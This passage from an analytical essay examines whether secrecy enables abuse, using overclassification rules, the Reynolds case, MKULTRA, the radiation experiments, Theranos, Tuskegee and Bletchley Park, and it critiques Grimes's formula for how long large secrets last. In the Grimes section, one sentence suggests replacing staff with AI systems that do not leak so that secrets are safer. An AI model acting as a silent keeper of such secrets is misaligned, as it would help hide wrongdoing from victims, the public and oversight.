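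Ellsberg's account is one man's observation, and the effect he describes is not inevitable, since he himself kept listening to critics of the war and eventually joined them. Aftergood offers a little support for the account, noting that individual classifiers seldom change their minds when challenged, whereas other officials reviewing the same decision often reverse it. Secrecy can also make people more open to argument. Donohue describes how delegates wrote the American constitution behind closed doors in 1787, and James Madison later said they could change their minds freely because they had not committed themselves in public. But those delegates disagreed with one another and had to put the finished text before the public, and neither check applies to an official who has chosen the only people allowed into a secret operation.

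### The ban on hiding wrongdoing

Section 1.7 of Obama's order bans the use of classification to hide lawbreaking, error or embarrassment. In the text published by the Information Security Oversight Office, the ban covers keeping information classified as well as classifying it in the first place. It also covers classification meant to restrain competition or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. The order still governed the system in September 2026, when the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* urged Congress to set the rules by law instead.

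The ban is weaker than it sounds because it depends on the official's motive. The words "in order to" mean a document can record a crime and still be properly classified, as long as the official marked it for a security reason. In the wiretap example, the official could say that the file would reveal how the agency taps telephones. That might be true, but someone reading the file could not tell whether it was the official's real reason.

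Enforcement is another weakness. Eddington complains that Congress has never banned the misuse of classification by statute, even after the intelligence scandals of the 1970s, and has left presidents to police their own branch of government. A president can rewrite an executive order at any time. The order encourages people with access to a secret to challenge its classification. It requires agencies to protect challengers from retribution and lets them appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. But this helps only if someone with access objects. The columnist cannot use the procedure because she has no access to the file.

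On paper, the penalties for overclassification have become stricter. Nixon's order threatened repeat offenders with a reprimand, while Obama's allows punishment even for negligence. Goitein says that nobody has ever faced serious consequences for overclassifying, and that agencies have no regular way of finding out who does it. In 2010 Congress told inspectors general to investigate overclassification but did not define the word. According to Aftergood (2016), who testified to a House committee, the inspectors assumed that a secret was proper if it met the order's criteria, so they missed all the information that officials could lawfully classify but had no need to.

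Section 1.7 still has some value because it gives an honest insider a written rule to cite and makes it harder for an official to say openly that a document was classified to avoid embarrassment. A stricter rule that banned classifying any document that shows wrongdoing could be dangerous, since the same document might name an informant whom the wrongdoers had put at risk.

### United States v. Reynolds

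The Supreme Court set out the modern state secrets privilege in 1953, in a case about a plane crash. On 6 October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber took off to test secret electronic equipment, with nine crew members and four civilian observers aboard. An engine caught fire and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing six of the crew and three of the civilians. The civilians' widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements the three surviving crew members had given to investigators.

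The Air Force refused. Its secretary told the court that the plane had been on a highly secret mission, and its chief lawyer swore that handing over the papers would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. The Air Force offered instead to let the survivors testify about anything that was not classified. The trial judge, William Kirkpatrick, ordered the government to show him the documents privately so that he could decide what the widows should see. When the government refused, he treated the negligence as proved and awarded damages. An appeals court upheld his decision.

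The Supreme Court reversed it by six votes to three. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that the head of a department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter, and that judges must not surrender control of the evidence to "the caprice of executive officers". But he added that a judge should not insist on reading the evidence, even alone, if the circumstances show a reasonable danger that it would expose military secrets. How far a judge should probe depends on how badly the other side needs the evidence, but no need can overcome the privilege once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake. The majority thought that the widows could have tried to prove their case with the survivors' testimony, and upheld the government's claim without reading the report. The widows later settled for less than Kirkpatrick had awarded them.

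In 2000 Judith Loether, whose father had died in the crash, found the declassified report through a website. The investigators had concluded that the plane was unsafe to fly because the Air Force had not fitted heat shields that its own technical orders required. Nobody had properly briefed the civilians on what to do in an emergency. The report did not explain how the secret equipment worked.

The families concluded that the Air Force had lied to hide its negligence. They went back to court, but lost in 2005. The appeals court required them to prove that officials had deliberately deceived the judges, and it found that the Air Force's statements could reasonably be read as true, because the officials might have meant secrets about the B-29 itself, not just the equipment it was carrying. That is possible. When the Air Force made its claim in 1950, B-29s were bombing North Korea, and an account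 of the plane's faults might have interested an enemy. But the Soviet Union had already built a copy of the B-29 from American bombers that had landed on its territory during the Second World War.

The 2005 ruling established only that the families could not prove fraud, not that every page of the report deserved protection. It is hard to see what an enemy could have learned from the failure to brief the passengers. Kirkpatrick could have separated the passages about that failure from anything sensitive if the government had let him read the report. The case shows that judges accepted a claim of secrecy over evidence of negligence without checking it, but it does not prove some critics' belief that the privilege began with a lie.

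Judges have used the state secrets privilege to end whole lawsuits. In 2007 a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen who said that the CIA had mistaken him for a terrorist, imprisoned him in Afghanistan and abused him. The court did not decide whether his account was true. Five years later the European Court of Human Rights found it proved beyond reasonable doubt, in a case el-Masri brought against Macedonia, which had handed him to the CIA.

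### Should illegality defeat secrecy?

American judges generally treat the legality of the government's conduct as irrelevant to whether it may keep that conduct secret. *Illegal Secrets* (Condon, 2014) gives several examples from lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2012 an appeals court let the CIA withhold records about waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning widely regarded as torture, because it counted as an "intelligence method" whether or not it was legal. The same year a district court considered whether the government could keep its interpretation of a surveillance law secret. The judge held that it did not matter whether officials had misled Congress about how much surveillance the law allowed.

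Condon, a law professor, thinks this is backwards. Hiding wrongdoing is the most tempting and least legitimate use of secrecy, so judges should be more suspicious when they see signs of wrongdoing. Condon proposes that if someone has already established that the government acted illegally, judges should normally order disclosure and allow secrecy only for the most pressing and exceptional security reasons. If the illegality is only alleged, judges should ask whether secrecy would prevent the public from debating it. A more plausible allegation makes a stronger case for disclosure.

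Condon also disputes the idea that a secret becomes much less dangerous once people know it exists. Americans learned in 2005 that the National Security Agency was conducting surveillance without warrants, so the programme was no longer a deep secret. USA Today reported in 2006 that the agency was also collecting records of tens of millions of Americans' telephone calls, but the public did not see documentary proof, or the programme's full scope, until Snowden's leaks in 2013. Until then, officials could release the details that suited them and withhold those people needed to judge whether the surveillance was legal. This is a good objection to relying on second-order disclosure alone, because knowing that a secret exists helps people only if they can find out enough to act on it.

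The government replies that judges are not competent to weigh the risks of disclosure. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in CIA v. Sims (1985), holding that the agency's director knows "the whole picture" and judges do not. A detail that looks harmless to a judge may be exactly what a foreign intelligence service needs, and a judge who wrongly orders its release could get an agent killed.

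This is a serious argument for withholding names and methods, but a weaker reason to trust whoever first classified a document. The panel that hears appeals under Obama's order is made up of officials from the security agencies, who do have something close to the whole picture. According to Aftergood, between 1996 and 2011 it fully declassified 24 per cent of the disputed documents it reviewed and partly declassified another 40 per cent. These figures overstate the general rate of error, because people appeal the decisions that look most doubtful, and most of the documents were decades old. Even so, the agencies had been insisting that those documents were dangerous.

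The argument also gives no reason to treat illegality as irrelevant. Judges routinely decide what is legal. In December 2013, after Snowden had leaked proof of the telephone programme, one federal judge found that it probably violated the Constitution, and another upheld it eleven days later. Their disagreement shows how uncertain a finding of illegality can be, which is a problem for Condon's proposal. But both judges understood the question, and the people who sued would have struggled to get it heard without the leaked documents.

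Condon's proposal has more trouble with cases where the only proof of a crime is in the secret file. The columnist must make a plausible allegation to obtain the records, but she may not be able to make one without them. Eddington suggests getting around this by requiring judges to read disputed records themselves, with help from a security-cleared expert who works for the court. That would answer much of the complaint about competence. But Eddington would also forbid the government to withhold anything from records that reveal wrongdoing, even the name of a current informant. In some cases, that could harm the people who helped expose the wrongdoing.

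## Cases of abuse under secrecy, and cases that do not fit

The columnist and her wiretap were imaginary, so they cannot prove that security rules protect wrongdoing in practice. Real cases are better evidence, and four questions make them easier to compare: what did the organisation hide, what real security reason did it have, what did secrecy allow people to do, and how did the case end?

The best-documented case is the radiation research on human beings that the US government sponsored from the 1940s to the 1970s. In January 1994, President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) to investigate it, and the committee reported in 1995. According to the Department of Energy's *Building Public Trust*, the government declassified about 7,000 documents for the investigation.

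### The plutonium injections

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the American bomb programme injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients. Scientists had first made plutonium in 1941, in amounts so small that they worried little about handling it, according to *The Human Plutonium Injection Experiments* (1995). Once the programme was making enough for bombs, its doctors needed to know how much a worker could safely absorb. The Nuclear Museum says they wanted to estimate how much plutonium remained in a person's body from the amount in their excreta. The results might protect workers, but nobody expected the injections to help the patients. The doctors thought most of the patients did not have long to live, although several survived for decades.

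During the war the word "plutonium" was secret, so a doctor could not have fully explained the experiment without revealing part of the bomb project. But most of the injections came after August 1945, when the government had already told the world about both the bomb and plutonium.

In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, who had been the project's deputy medical director, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients because he thought the existing rules allowed its release. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the programme the next month and soon overruled him. ACHRE found the reasons in a note that an AEC declassification officer wrote on 28 February 1947. The officer thought that the report's "coldly scientific manner" would make a very bad impression on the public, and that the experimenters and the government were open to a "devastating lawsuit" unless the experimenters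 could document consent.

The same officer thought it unlikely that the doctors had acted without consent. ACHRE could not tell whether the officer believed this or was writing carefully in case of a lawsuit. One of the Chicago doctors said in 1974 that the patients there had agreed orally, but the AEC had no written evidence of it.

On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC made the policy general. In a memorandum quoted in Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994), he asked staff to release nothing about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to classify such papers as Secret. The modern ban on classifying documents to hide wrongdoing did not yet exist. At first, staff applied the instruction so strictly that they included routine checks on workers and accidental exposures. In a May note cited by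 ACHRE, Haywood's colleague Colonel Cooney narrowed it to cases where someone had intentionally put material into a person. Staff could then release much harmless information, but the deliberate experiments stayed secret.

In public, AEC officials still maintained that only national security justified secrecy. Carroll Wilson, the commission's general manager, discussed the security rules that summer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a journal that many nuclear scientists read, and said the AEC was reviewing policies it had inherited from the War Department. But public relations and insurance officials kept reading medical reports before their release until at least April 1949. In one case, an insurance official warned that a study might "arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees, but did not oppose publication.

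ACHRE allowed that some AEC officials may have believed bad publicity was a security problem, because a scandal that turned Americans against nuclear research might have left the country with fewer weapons to face the Soviet Union. But almost any agency could make the same argument about almost any scandal, and voters are supposed to be able to turn against a programme when they learn what it does.

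The AEC's secrecy cannot have caused most of the injections, because 17 of the 18 took place before Haywood wrote. But it did stop the patients and their families from finding out, suing or asking for medical checks, and other doctors from objecting. In 1950 Wright Langham, a Los Alamos chemist, and the Rochester doctors wrote up the results. Safety rules for plutonium workers relied heavily on their report, but the AEC marked it Confidential, and the public could not get it until 1971.

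### Secret rules about consent

The AEC's leaders disapproved of what they had inherited. In April 1947 Wilson set two conditions for experiments on patients. There had to be some expectation that the treatment might help the patient, and at least two doctors had to certify in writing that the patient understood and was willing. In November he wrote of "informed consent in writing". These rules were strict for the time, but ACHRE found that hardly anyone in the AEC's research community received them. In its summary of the committee's findings, AIP also notes that such guidelines often did not reach the experimenters who needed them.

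Officials also used the conditions, which were written to protect patients, to decide which old experiments they could declassify. Any experiment that had not met them had to stay secret. In July 1947 the declassification officer at Argonne, a government laboratory near Chicago, asked the AEC to release two of the plutonium reports. The directors of the laboratory's biology and health divisions thought releasing them would not harm the national interest. The AEC refused, on the grounds that the doctors had not given the plutonium "for therapeutic reasons".

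The Defense Department did something similar in 1953, when Secretary Charles Wilson issued a memorandum on human experiments and kept the memorandum itself secret.

Officials relied much less on classification after 1950, and by 1955 less than 5 per cent of the AEC's medical programme was classified. But they still concealed work in other ways. They told attendees at military medicine meetings that certain information was unclassified but should not reach the press. Researchers measuring fallout used a cover story to collect the bones of stillborn babies. ACHRE could not work out why the AEC denied sponsoring any human experiments while its own Isotopes Division was advertising their success.

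In 1986 Representative Edward Markey issued a congressional staff report that few people noticed. According to *U.S. Government-Sponsored Radiation Research on Humans 1945-1975* (McCally and Cassel, 1994), it documented most of the experiments that shocked Americans seven years later. The outcry came in late 1993, after a New Mexico newspaper had named some of the plutonium patients. Being able to picture the victims probably made people care more than the figures in the staff report had.

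Even then, the investigators could not reconstruct everything. Auditors had counted 13 times the government had intentionally released radiation into the environment, but the agencies found far more when they searched their own files. ACHRE complained that officials had not kept adequate records of the risks they exposed people to.

### MKULTRA

In April 1953 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, approved MKULTRA, a programme to find drugs and other means of controlling human behaviour. The chemist Sidney Gottlieb ran it. The historian Stephen Kinzer told a House task force that Gottlieb's experiments took place in prisons, clinics and safe houses on three continents, and that they amounted to medical torture. He also said that nobody knows how many people were victims (Kinzer (2026), *Testimony of Stephen Kinzer*). In one project, undercover narcotics officers working for the CIA gave people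 LSD without their knowledge. An officer might meet someone in a bar, invite them to a safe house and put the drug in their drink, with no doctor present.

The CIA had heard that the Soviet Union was trying to buy the world's supply of LSD, and one officer later recalled that "we were literally terrified", according to a Senate investigation reprinted in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977). This fear explains why the CIA wanted to understand the drug, but not why it had to hide the research from its own lawyers and doctors.

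In 1963 the CIA's inspector general said the programme was so sensitive because many doctors would consider the research unethical, some of it might be illegal, and the tests put the rights and interests of American citizens at risk. The inspector general also warned that disclosure could anger the American public and prompt foreign intelligence services to respond. Only the concern about foreign services had much to do with security.

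Secrecy let MKULTRA avoid the CIA's own controls. Gottlieb's division could spend 6 per cent of its research budget without formal contracts. The agency's top lawyer did not learn about the covert LSD tests until the 1970s, and inspectors who examined the division in 1957 did not find them. The head of the CIA's audit branch later complained that MKULTRA had often been a way to "escape normal administrative controls for research that is not especially sensitive".

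The secrecy also put people in danger. In November 1953 Gottlieb and a colleague gave LSD to a group of scientists without warning them. One of them, an Army employee called Frank Olson, became disturbed and fell to his death from a New York hotel window just over a week later. The CIA treated his death as suicide, which Kinzer doubts. It did not tell Olson's family or the Army about the drug. The Army later began its own LSD field tests, partly because it believed the drug had never caused lasting harm.

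Dulles sent critical letters to Gottlieb and another official over Olson's death, but his deputy sent word to them that the letters were not reprimands. The testing continued for almost ten more years, stopping in 1963 after a member of the inspector general's staff discovered it by chance and the inspector general recommended ending it. Richard Helms, who had proposed MKULTRA and now ran the CIA's covert operations, spent much of the next year asking to resume the tests.

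Helms became director of the CIA in 1966. When he and Gottlieb were about to leave in 1973, they had the files destroyed. The House Oversight Committee's *Luna Opens Hearing on MKULTRA Project Transparency* (2026) records the chair's statement that the head of the agency's records centre protested in writing and that neither man ever faced charges over the destruction. Seven boxes survived because the finance section had sent them to storage with its own papers in 1970, contrary to normal practice. An employee answering a Freedom of Information Act request found them in 1977. They covered 149 subprojects and, according to Senator Edward Kennedy, 86 universities or institutions. Most of the papers were financial, so they contain much more about what the CIA paid for than about what happened to the people it drugged.

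### Theranos

This kind of concealment does not require classification. Theranos, a California company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, said it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood, but hid that its device could not do most of them. Tyler Shultz, a former employee, told the Texas Lawbook that the company secretly used other manufacturers' machines, often diluting the samples, and that the colleagues he worked with had never seen the device.

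A young company has good reason to hide a new machine's design from larger rivals. Theranos used that reason to hide its machine's failures too. According to Global Compliance News' *United States takeaways from Holmes unsuccessful trade secret defense* (2022), witnesses at Holmes's trial described how the company cited trade secrets to keep teams apart and limit what investors could see. A worker who saw one bad result could not easily tell whether it was an isolated fault or typical of the machine.

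At Theranos, confidentiality agreements discouraged disclosure much as criminal penalties do in government. Erika Cheung, a former laboratory worker, received a lawyer's letter accusing her of disclosing trade secrets. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that a man had waited in a car all day to hand it to her. The company also paid private investigators $150,000 for a project named after Cheung and Shultz, according to My Central Oregon's *Elizabeth Holmes criminal trial dominated by allegations of deception and intimidation*. Shultz's family spent more than $400,000 on lawyers. "Fraud is not a trade secret," Shultz said, as quoted in Mondaq's *Theranos whistleblower claims fraud is not a trade secret*.

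Commentators disagree about how much legal protection whistleblowers have. IPWatchdog's *The Dark Side of Secrecy* (2019) points to strong safeguards in federal law for people who take confidential information to the authorities. Rogal (2021), in *Secrets, Lies, and Lessons from the Theranos Scandal*, found that the protections open to a Theranos whistleblower were neither easy to use nor certain. Even protections that would hold up in court may be of little help to a recent graduate who cannot afford a lawsuit.

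Still, the company's secret did not last long once it began selling tests to the public. It opened its first centres in pharmacies in 2013, and the Wall Street Journal exposed it in 2015, with help from Shultz. Cheung complained to regulators, who banned Holmes from running a laboratory company for two years. Theranos had to withdraw or correct tens of thousands of results, and in January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors. Theranos's patients had protections that the people whom the CIA drugged in safe houses lacked. Patients could compare their results with another laboratory's, inspectors could enter the building, and the company could not jail leakers.

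### Abuse in the open

The Tuskegee syphilis study is hard to reconcile with the idea that serious abuse needs secrecy. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis and about 200 who did not. Its doctors told the men that they were treating them for "bad blood", but they actually wanted to see how syphilis progressed without treatment. They withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure in the 1940s.

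No one classified the Tuskegee syphilis study, and there was no security reason to. Its doctors published their findings in medical journals for decades, and the first main paper, in 1936, had the words "untreated syphilis" in its title. In 1965 a Detroit cardiologist, Irwin Schatz, read one of the articles and wrote to protest, but got no reply. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service, began complaining internally the following year. In 1969 a panel of doctors reviewed the study and decided to continue it. It ended only in 1972, after Buxtun took the story to the Associated Press.

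The doctors did hide the truth from the men, who would presumably have sought treatment if they had known. A defender of the claim that secrecy breeds abuse could fairly point to this. But it was ordinary deception of patients by doctors they trusted. It required no clearances or sealed files, and a law against excessive classification would not have stopped it.

Many of the published radiation experiments were similar, and ACHRE acknowledged that even the popular press had covered some of them at the time. At Vanderbilt University in the late 1940s, doctors gave about 800 pregnant women a drink containing radioactive iron, then published the results. Some of the women sued in the 1990s, saying that nobody had told them the drink was radioactive. Again, publication had informed people other than the subjects. ACHRE pointed out that a government can make information public in a form so technical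 or expensive that citizens still cannot use it.

The readers of those journals were also unlikely to object to abuse. Most were doctors with much the same training and assumptions as the authors, and in the Tuskegee case many probably shared their indifference to poor Black patients. Pozen's point about deep secrets, that it matters who knows as well as how many, applies to open information too, because a thousand specialists may accept something that a single newspaper reader would find appalling.

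The Tuskegee study was open, yet government doctors mistreated patients in it for 40 years. Doctors on the bomb project may likewise have injected patients with plutonium mainly because medicine at the time tolerated such mistreatment. Secrecy may have made the injections easier, but it was not the only cause.

### Secrecy without known abuse

Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War, is a problem for the claim in the opposite way, because its work was kept secret for decades and no abuse comparable to MKULTRA has emerged. By the end of the war nearly 10,000 people worked there, reading German messages that the senders thought were secure. Most of them said nothing about it for about 30 years. The British public learned the story in 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published *The Ultra Secret*.

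Britain had a very strong security reason for keeping its codebreaking secret during the war. If Germany had discovered that Britain was reading its messages, it could have changed its ciphers, and the Allies would have lost one of their best sources of intelligence. The case for secrecy was weaker after 1945, although other countries still used similar cipher machines. Because the secrecy continued, Tommy Flowers, the engineer who built Bletchley's Colossus computers, could not tell anyone what he had achieved, and other people got the credit for inventing the electronic computer. That was unfair to Flowers, but it was not an abuse of power in the sense used here.

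Winterbotham's book did make one terrible accusation, that Winston Churchill had known in advance about the German air raid on Coventry in November 1940 and had let it happen to protect the secret. Historians who studied the records later largely rejected this, because the decoded messages had not clearly identified Coventry as the target. Innocent officials also need records, since the accusation would be much harder to refute if the British government had burned its files as Helms did.

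Bletchley must have turned out so differently from MKULTRA partly because of the work itself. The codebreakers needed intercepted enemy messages, whereas Gottlieb needed human subjects and preferred people who were unlikely to complain. Military commanders also acted on Bletchley's results and would soon have noticed if they were worthless. Gottlieb's safe houses produced so little usable science that the inspector general doubted their value, but nobody outside the programme was waiting for the results.

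The same skills can be used against a country's own citizens. From 1945 to 1975, American codebreakers obtained copies of international telegrams from US telegraph companies, without warrants, in a secret programme called SHAMROCK. They were in much the same profession as the people at Bletchley and kept their secret for about as long. Bletchley's record is therefore not a good reason to trust codebreakers in general, and cleverness and patriotism do not guarantee that a small secret staff will behave well.

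### What the surviving cases can prove

The known cases are not a fair sample of secret programmes. A government might have 1,000 secret programmes, 50 of them abusive. If half of the abusive ones come out because victims and reporters investigate them, but only 2 per cent of the harmless ones come out because a historian takes an interest, the known cases will be 25 abusive programmes and 19 harmless ones. A reader would conclude that most of the government's secret programmes are abusive, although 95 per cent of them are not.

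The error can also run the other way, since wrongdoers have more reason to destroy their files. If only five of the 50 abusive programmes became public, along with half of the harmless ones, abuse would look about five times rarer than it was. MKULTRA was nearly such a case. Investigators in 1975 knew about the programme because an inspector general's report had survived, but without the misplaced boxes much less would be known about its size. Nobody knows which of the two errors is larger, so we cannot estimate how common abuse is from four or five famous cases.

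Missing records also encourage guesswork. The journalist Tom O'Neill told the House task force in June 2026 that MKULTRA's victims could number in the tens of thousands, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2026). He may be right, but with the files gone, neither he nor the CIA can settle the number. Truthdig's *Millennial MAGA Meets MKULTRA* accused the hearing of favouring conspiracy over the documented history. More evidence may emerge, since Cathell (2026), in *CIA declassifying newly discovered MKUltra documents*, reported the task force chair's statement that the CIA was preparing to release recently found files.

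The cases are more useful as evidence about how secrecy works, because a single case can show what happened when more people found out. The CIA official who objected most strongly to the LSD tests in 1963 had been the inspector general in 1957, when his inspectors missed them. Senate investigators thought he might have ended the tests then if anyone had told him. That is fairly good evidence that compartmentation prolonged them by several years. It is not proof, because telling one more person helps only if that person is willing to object, and Helms said he briefed the CIA's director in May 1963 and the director "indicated no disagreement".

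Abuse in the radiation experiments did not fade after 1950, when officials largely stopped classifying the research, which suggests that classification was not the main cause. McCally and Cassel list experiments that continued into the 1970s, including one at Oak Ridge in which nearly 200 cancer patients received whole-body radiation, some at high doses. Not every such experiment was abusive, and doctors sometimes hoped to help the patient. But openness towards other researchers did not guarantee that patients knew what they were agreeing to.

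The evidence that secrecy prolongs abuse and keeps victims from getting redress is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it causes abuse. Theranos is a partial exception, because the fraud consisted of hiding a fact that would have ended the business. In the medical cases, the experimenters had other motives and might well have gone ahead even if their work had not been classified.

To measure how often secret programmes go wrong, someone would need to pick old ones at random and open all their files, whether or not anyone had suspected them. Even that would miss abuse in programmes whose managers kept no records. In 1963 the CIA's inspector general found that MKULTRA's managers were keeping no records of how they planned and approved their tests.

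## How long large secrets last

People who doubt stories of large secret plots often say that someone would have talked. If they are right, an organisation with thousands of staff could not hide wrongdoing or a powerful technology for long. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, traces one version of the argument to the philosopher Brian Keeley, who wrote in 1999 that bureaucracies contain "too many people with too many different agendas to be easily controlled". Only some of the cases described so far fit this view. Theranos's fraud came out two years after the company began selling tests in pharmacies, but nearly 10,000 people at Bletchley Park kept their secret for about 30 years.

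### A formula for leaks

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to quantify the claim. He assumes that N insiders know a secret and that each has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. He also assumes that insiders leak independently of one another and that a single leak ends the secret. He ignores the possibility of outsiders working it out for themselves.

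One insider keeps quiet for a year with probability 1 − p. Two insiders both keep quiet with probability (1 − p)^2, and all N of them do so with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them exposes the secret during the year is therefore:

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes then treats leaks as a Poisson process, the standard model for rare events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If events happen at a rate of φ a year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−φt), where e is about 2.718. So the chance L that the secret has come out by year t is:

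L = 1 − e^(−φt)

The result depends heavily on p, which nobody can observe directly. Grimes estimated it from three scandals. For each, he took the number of people involved and the time the secret lasted, assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by then, and solved the formula for the lowest p that fit.

PRISM, the National Security Agency (NSA) programme for collecting internet users' data that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, involved at most 30,000 people for six years, which gives a p of 4.09 in a million. For the Tuskegee syphilis study, Grimes used 6,700 people and 25 years, and got 4.20 in a million. For a scandal over unsound evidence from the FBI's forensic laboratory, he used 500 people and six years, and got 245 in a million, about 60 times the PRISM figure.

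Grimes applied the lowest of these estimates, chosen to favour the conspirators, to some popular conspiracy theories. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 had known that the Moon landings were fake, the secret would have had a 95 per cent chance of coming out within 3.68 years.

### Five thousand insiders, or fifty

Suppose an organisation has to keep a secret for five years and 5,000 people know it. If its staff are like the NSA's, p is 4.09 in a million and φ is about 0.02, or 2 per cent a year. Multiplying φ by five years gives about 0.1, so the chance of exposure within five years is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10 per cent. If its staff are like the FBI laboratory's, p is 2.45 in ten thousand, φ is about 71 per cent a year, and the chance of exposure within five years is about 97 per cent.

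| People who know | Chance of exposure in five years if p is 4.09 in a million | Chance of exposure in five years if p is 2.45 in ten thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10% | 97% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 6% |

With only 50 insiders, the secret would probably last five years even at the higher leak chance. Grimes calculated the largest group that could keep its risk of exposure below 5 per cent. At the lower leak chance, the limit is 1,257 people for ten years and 125 for a century. At the higher one, the ten-year limit would be only about 21 people, though a group that small can still do a lot.

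Small groups can keep secrets for a long time, so an organisation can make a secret safer by needing fewer people, for example by replacing staff with AI systems that do not leak. Ross similarly concludes that the argument against conspiracy theories that someone would have talked cannot rule out a plot that starts small and never needs new members.

### Two mistakes in the mathematics

The formula above assumes that the number of insiders stays the same. Grimes also considered plots involving a single event, after which the conspirators gradually die. His original paper took the yearly risk at the end of a period, when few conspirators were left, and applied it to the whole period. For 5,000 conspirators with an average age of 40, the calculated chance that the secret had come out rose to 38 per cent after 29 years and then fell. That is impossible, because a secret that has come out stays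 out. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader, nmrqip (2016), compared the error to a medical study in which dead patients "spring back into life".

Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction* by replacing φt with the integral of φ from the start of the plot to year t, which adds up the risk over time. He had written that the risk for a single-event plot would pass 5 per cent with about 650 participants. The corrected figure was about 1,328 over ten years. The results for a constant number of insiders did not change, so the table above still holds.

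The correction left another mistake in place. Grimes uses φ as a rate, but φ is a probability and can't exceed 1, whereas a million careless insiders might average ten leaks a year. As a result, the chance of exposure can't pass 63 per cent in the first year or reach 95 per cent in less than three years, however many people know. This is why Grimes's results for the biggest plots are so close together. A plot to suppress a cure for cancer, with 714,000 participants, would take 3.17 years to reach 95 per cent, not much less than the Moon hoax would.

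In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) used nearly the same leak chance but applied it per week instead of per year. A plot involving about 887,000 drug company employees then reached a 95 per cent chance of exposure in 45 weeks. Most of the difference comes from this change of unit, which should not affect the answer.

In the corrected formula, all N insiders keep quiet for t years with probability (1 − p)^(Nt), so the chance of exposure is 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt). The correction raises the 97 per cent in the table to 99.8 per cent and barely changes the other three figures. The mistake made very large conspiracies look more durable than they should have, but had little effect on small ones.

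### What three scandals can show

The choice of cases is a more serious problem than the mathematics. Grimes estimated p only from secrets that came out, and including secrets that are still being kept would lower the estimate. He accepts that this may bias the result, but thinks his generous estimates of how many people knew each secret more than make up for it.

The head counts are certainly too high. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. The 6,700 in the Tuskegee case are the officers of the whole Public Health Service in recent times, and the 500 in the FBI case are the bureau's modern forensic staff. Counting too many insiders makes each of them look more discreet than they were. Nobody knows whether this error is larger or smaller than the error from leaving out secrets that are still kept.

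Overestimating the number of insiders also makes small groups look too safe. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 employees knew about PRISM, each of them was about 100 times as likely to leak as Grimes's figure implies. A group of 50 such people would then have about a 10 per cent chance of exposure over five years, not 0.1 per cent. Grimes notes that only 28 FBI agents did the hair comparisons at the centre of the laboratory scandal. With 28 insiders instead of 500, the same calculation gives a group of 50 a risk of 63 per cent. Fewer insiders still mean less risk whatever p is, but the table probably understates the risk for groups of 50.

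Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes a related objection to Grimes's test of conspiracy theories. Hagen sees no reason why everybody at NASA would have had to know about a Moon hoax, and suggests that a few hundred might have been enough. With 300 insiders and Grimes's own value of p, the time needed for a 95 per cent chance of exposure rises from 3.68 years to more than 2,400. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of insiders, which Grimes largely assumed. There is better evidence against a Moon hoax. Hagen notes that Soviet astronomers tracked the mission and would have had a strong interest in exposing a fake.

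The assumption that leaks are independent is also doubtful. A harsh punishment can frighten a whole office into silence, and one published leak can encourage others. Leak chances also differ between organisations. Suppose half of all organisations with 5,000 insiders have the low leak chance and half have the high one. Their average five-year risk is about 53 per cent, halfway between 10 and 97. Putting the average leak chance into the formula would instead give 90 per cent, which underestimates how many secrets survive.

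Hagen also objects that Grimes counted only the 25 years of the Tuskegee study in which doctors withheld penicillin, although they had deceived the men since 1932. Using all 40 years lowers that estimate of p from 4.2 to 2.6 in a million. Hagen then argues that if 6,700 people could keep a secret for 40 years, no calculation can justify dismissing a theory about a plot of similar size and age. This goes too far, because one precedent shows only that such secrecy is possible. Even at Grimes's low estimate of the chance of a leak, only about a third of secrets shared by 6,700 people would last 40 years. The Tuskegee study is a poor example in any case, since its doctors published their results.

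### Biopreparat

The Soviet germ weapons programme is a useful test because it was very large and Grimes did not use it to estimate p. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the programme only months earlier. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. FAS's *Biological Weapons* dates Biopreparat's founding to 1973.

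The best-known staff figures come from Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports his estimate that Biopreparat employed about 40,000 people, including 9,000 scientists and engineers, and that about 70,000 worked on germ weapons across the Soviet state. FAS puts the total for the whole programme at 25,000 to 32,000.

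Biopreparat had existed for about 16 years when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in late October 1989 and described the programme to British officials. According to FAS, he was the first defector from Biopreparat, and the programme he revealed was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

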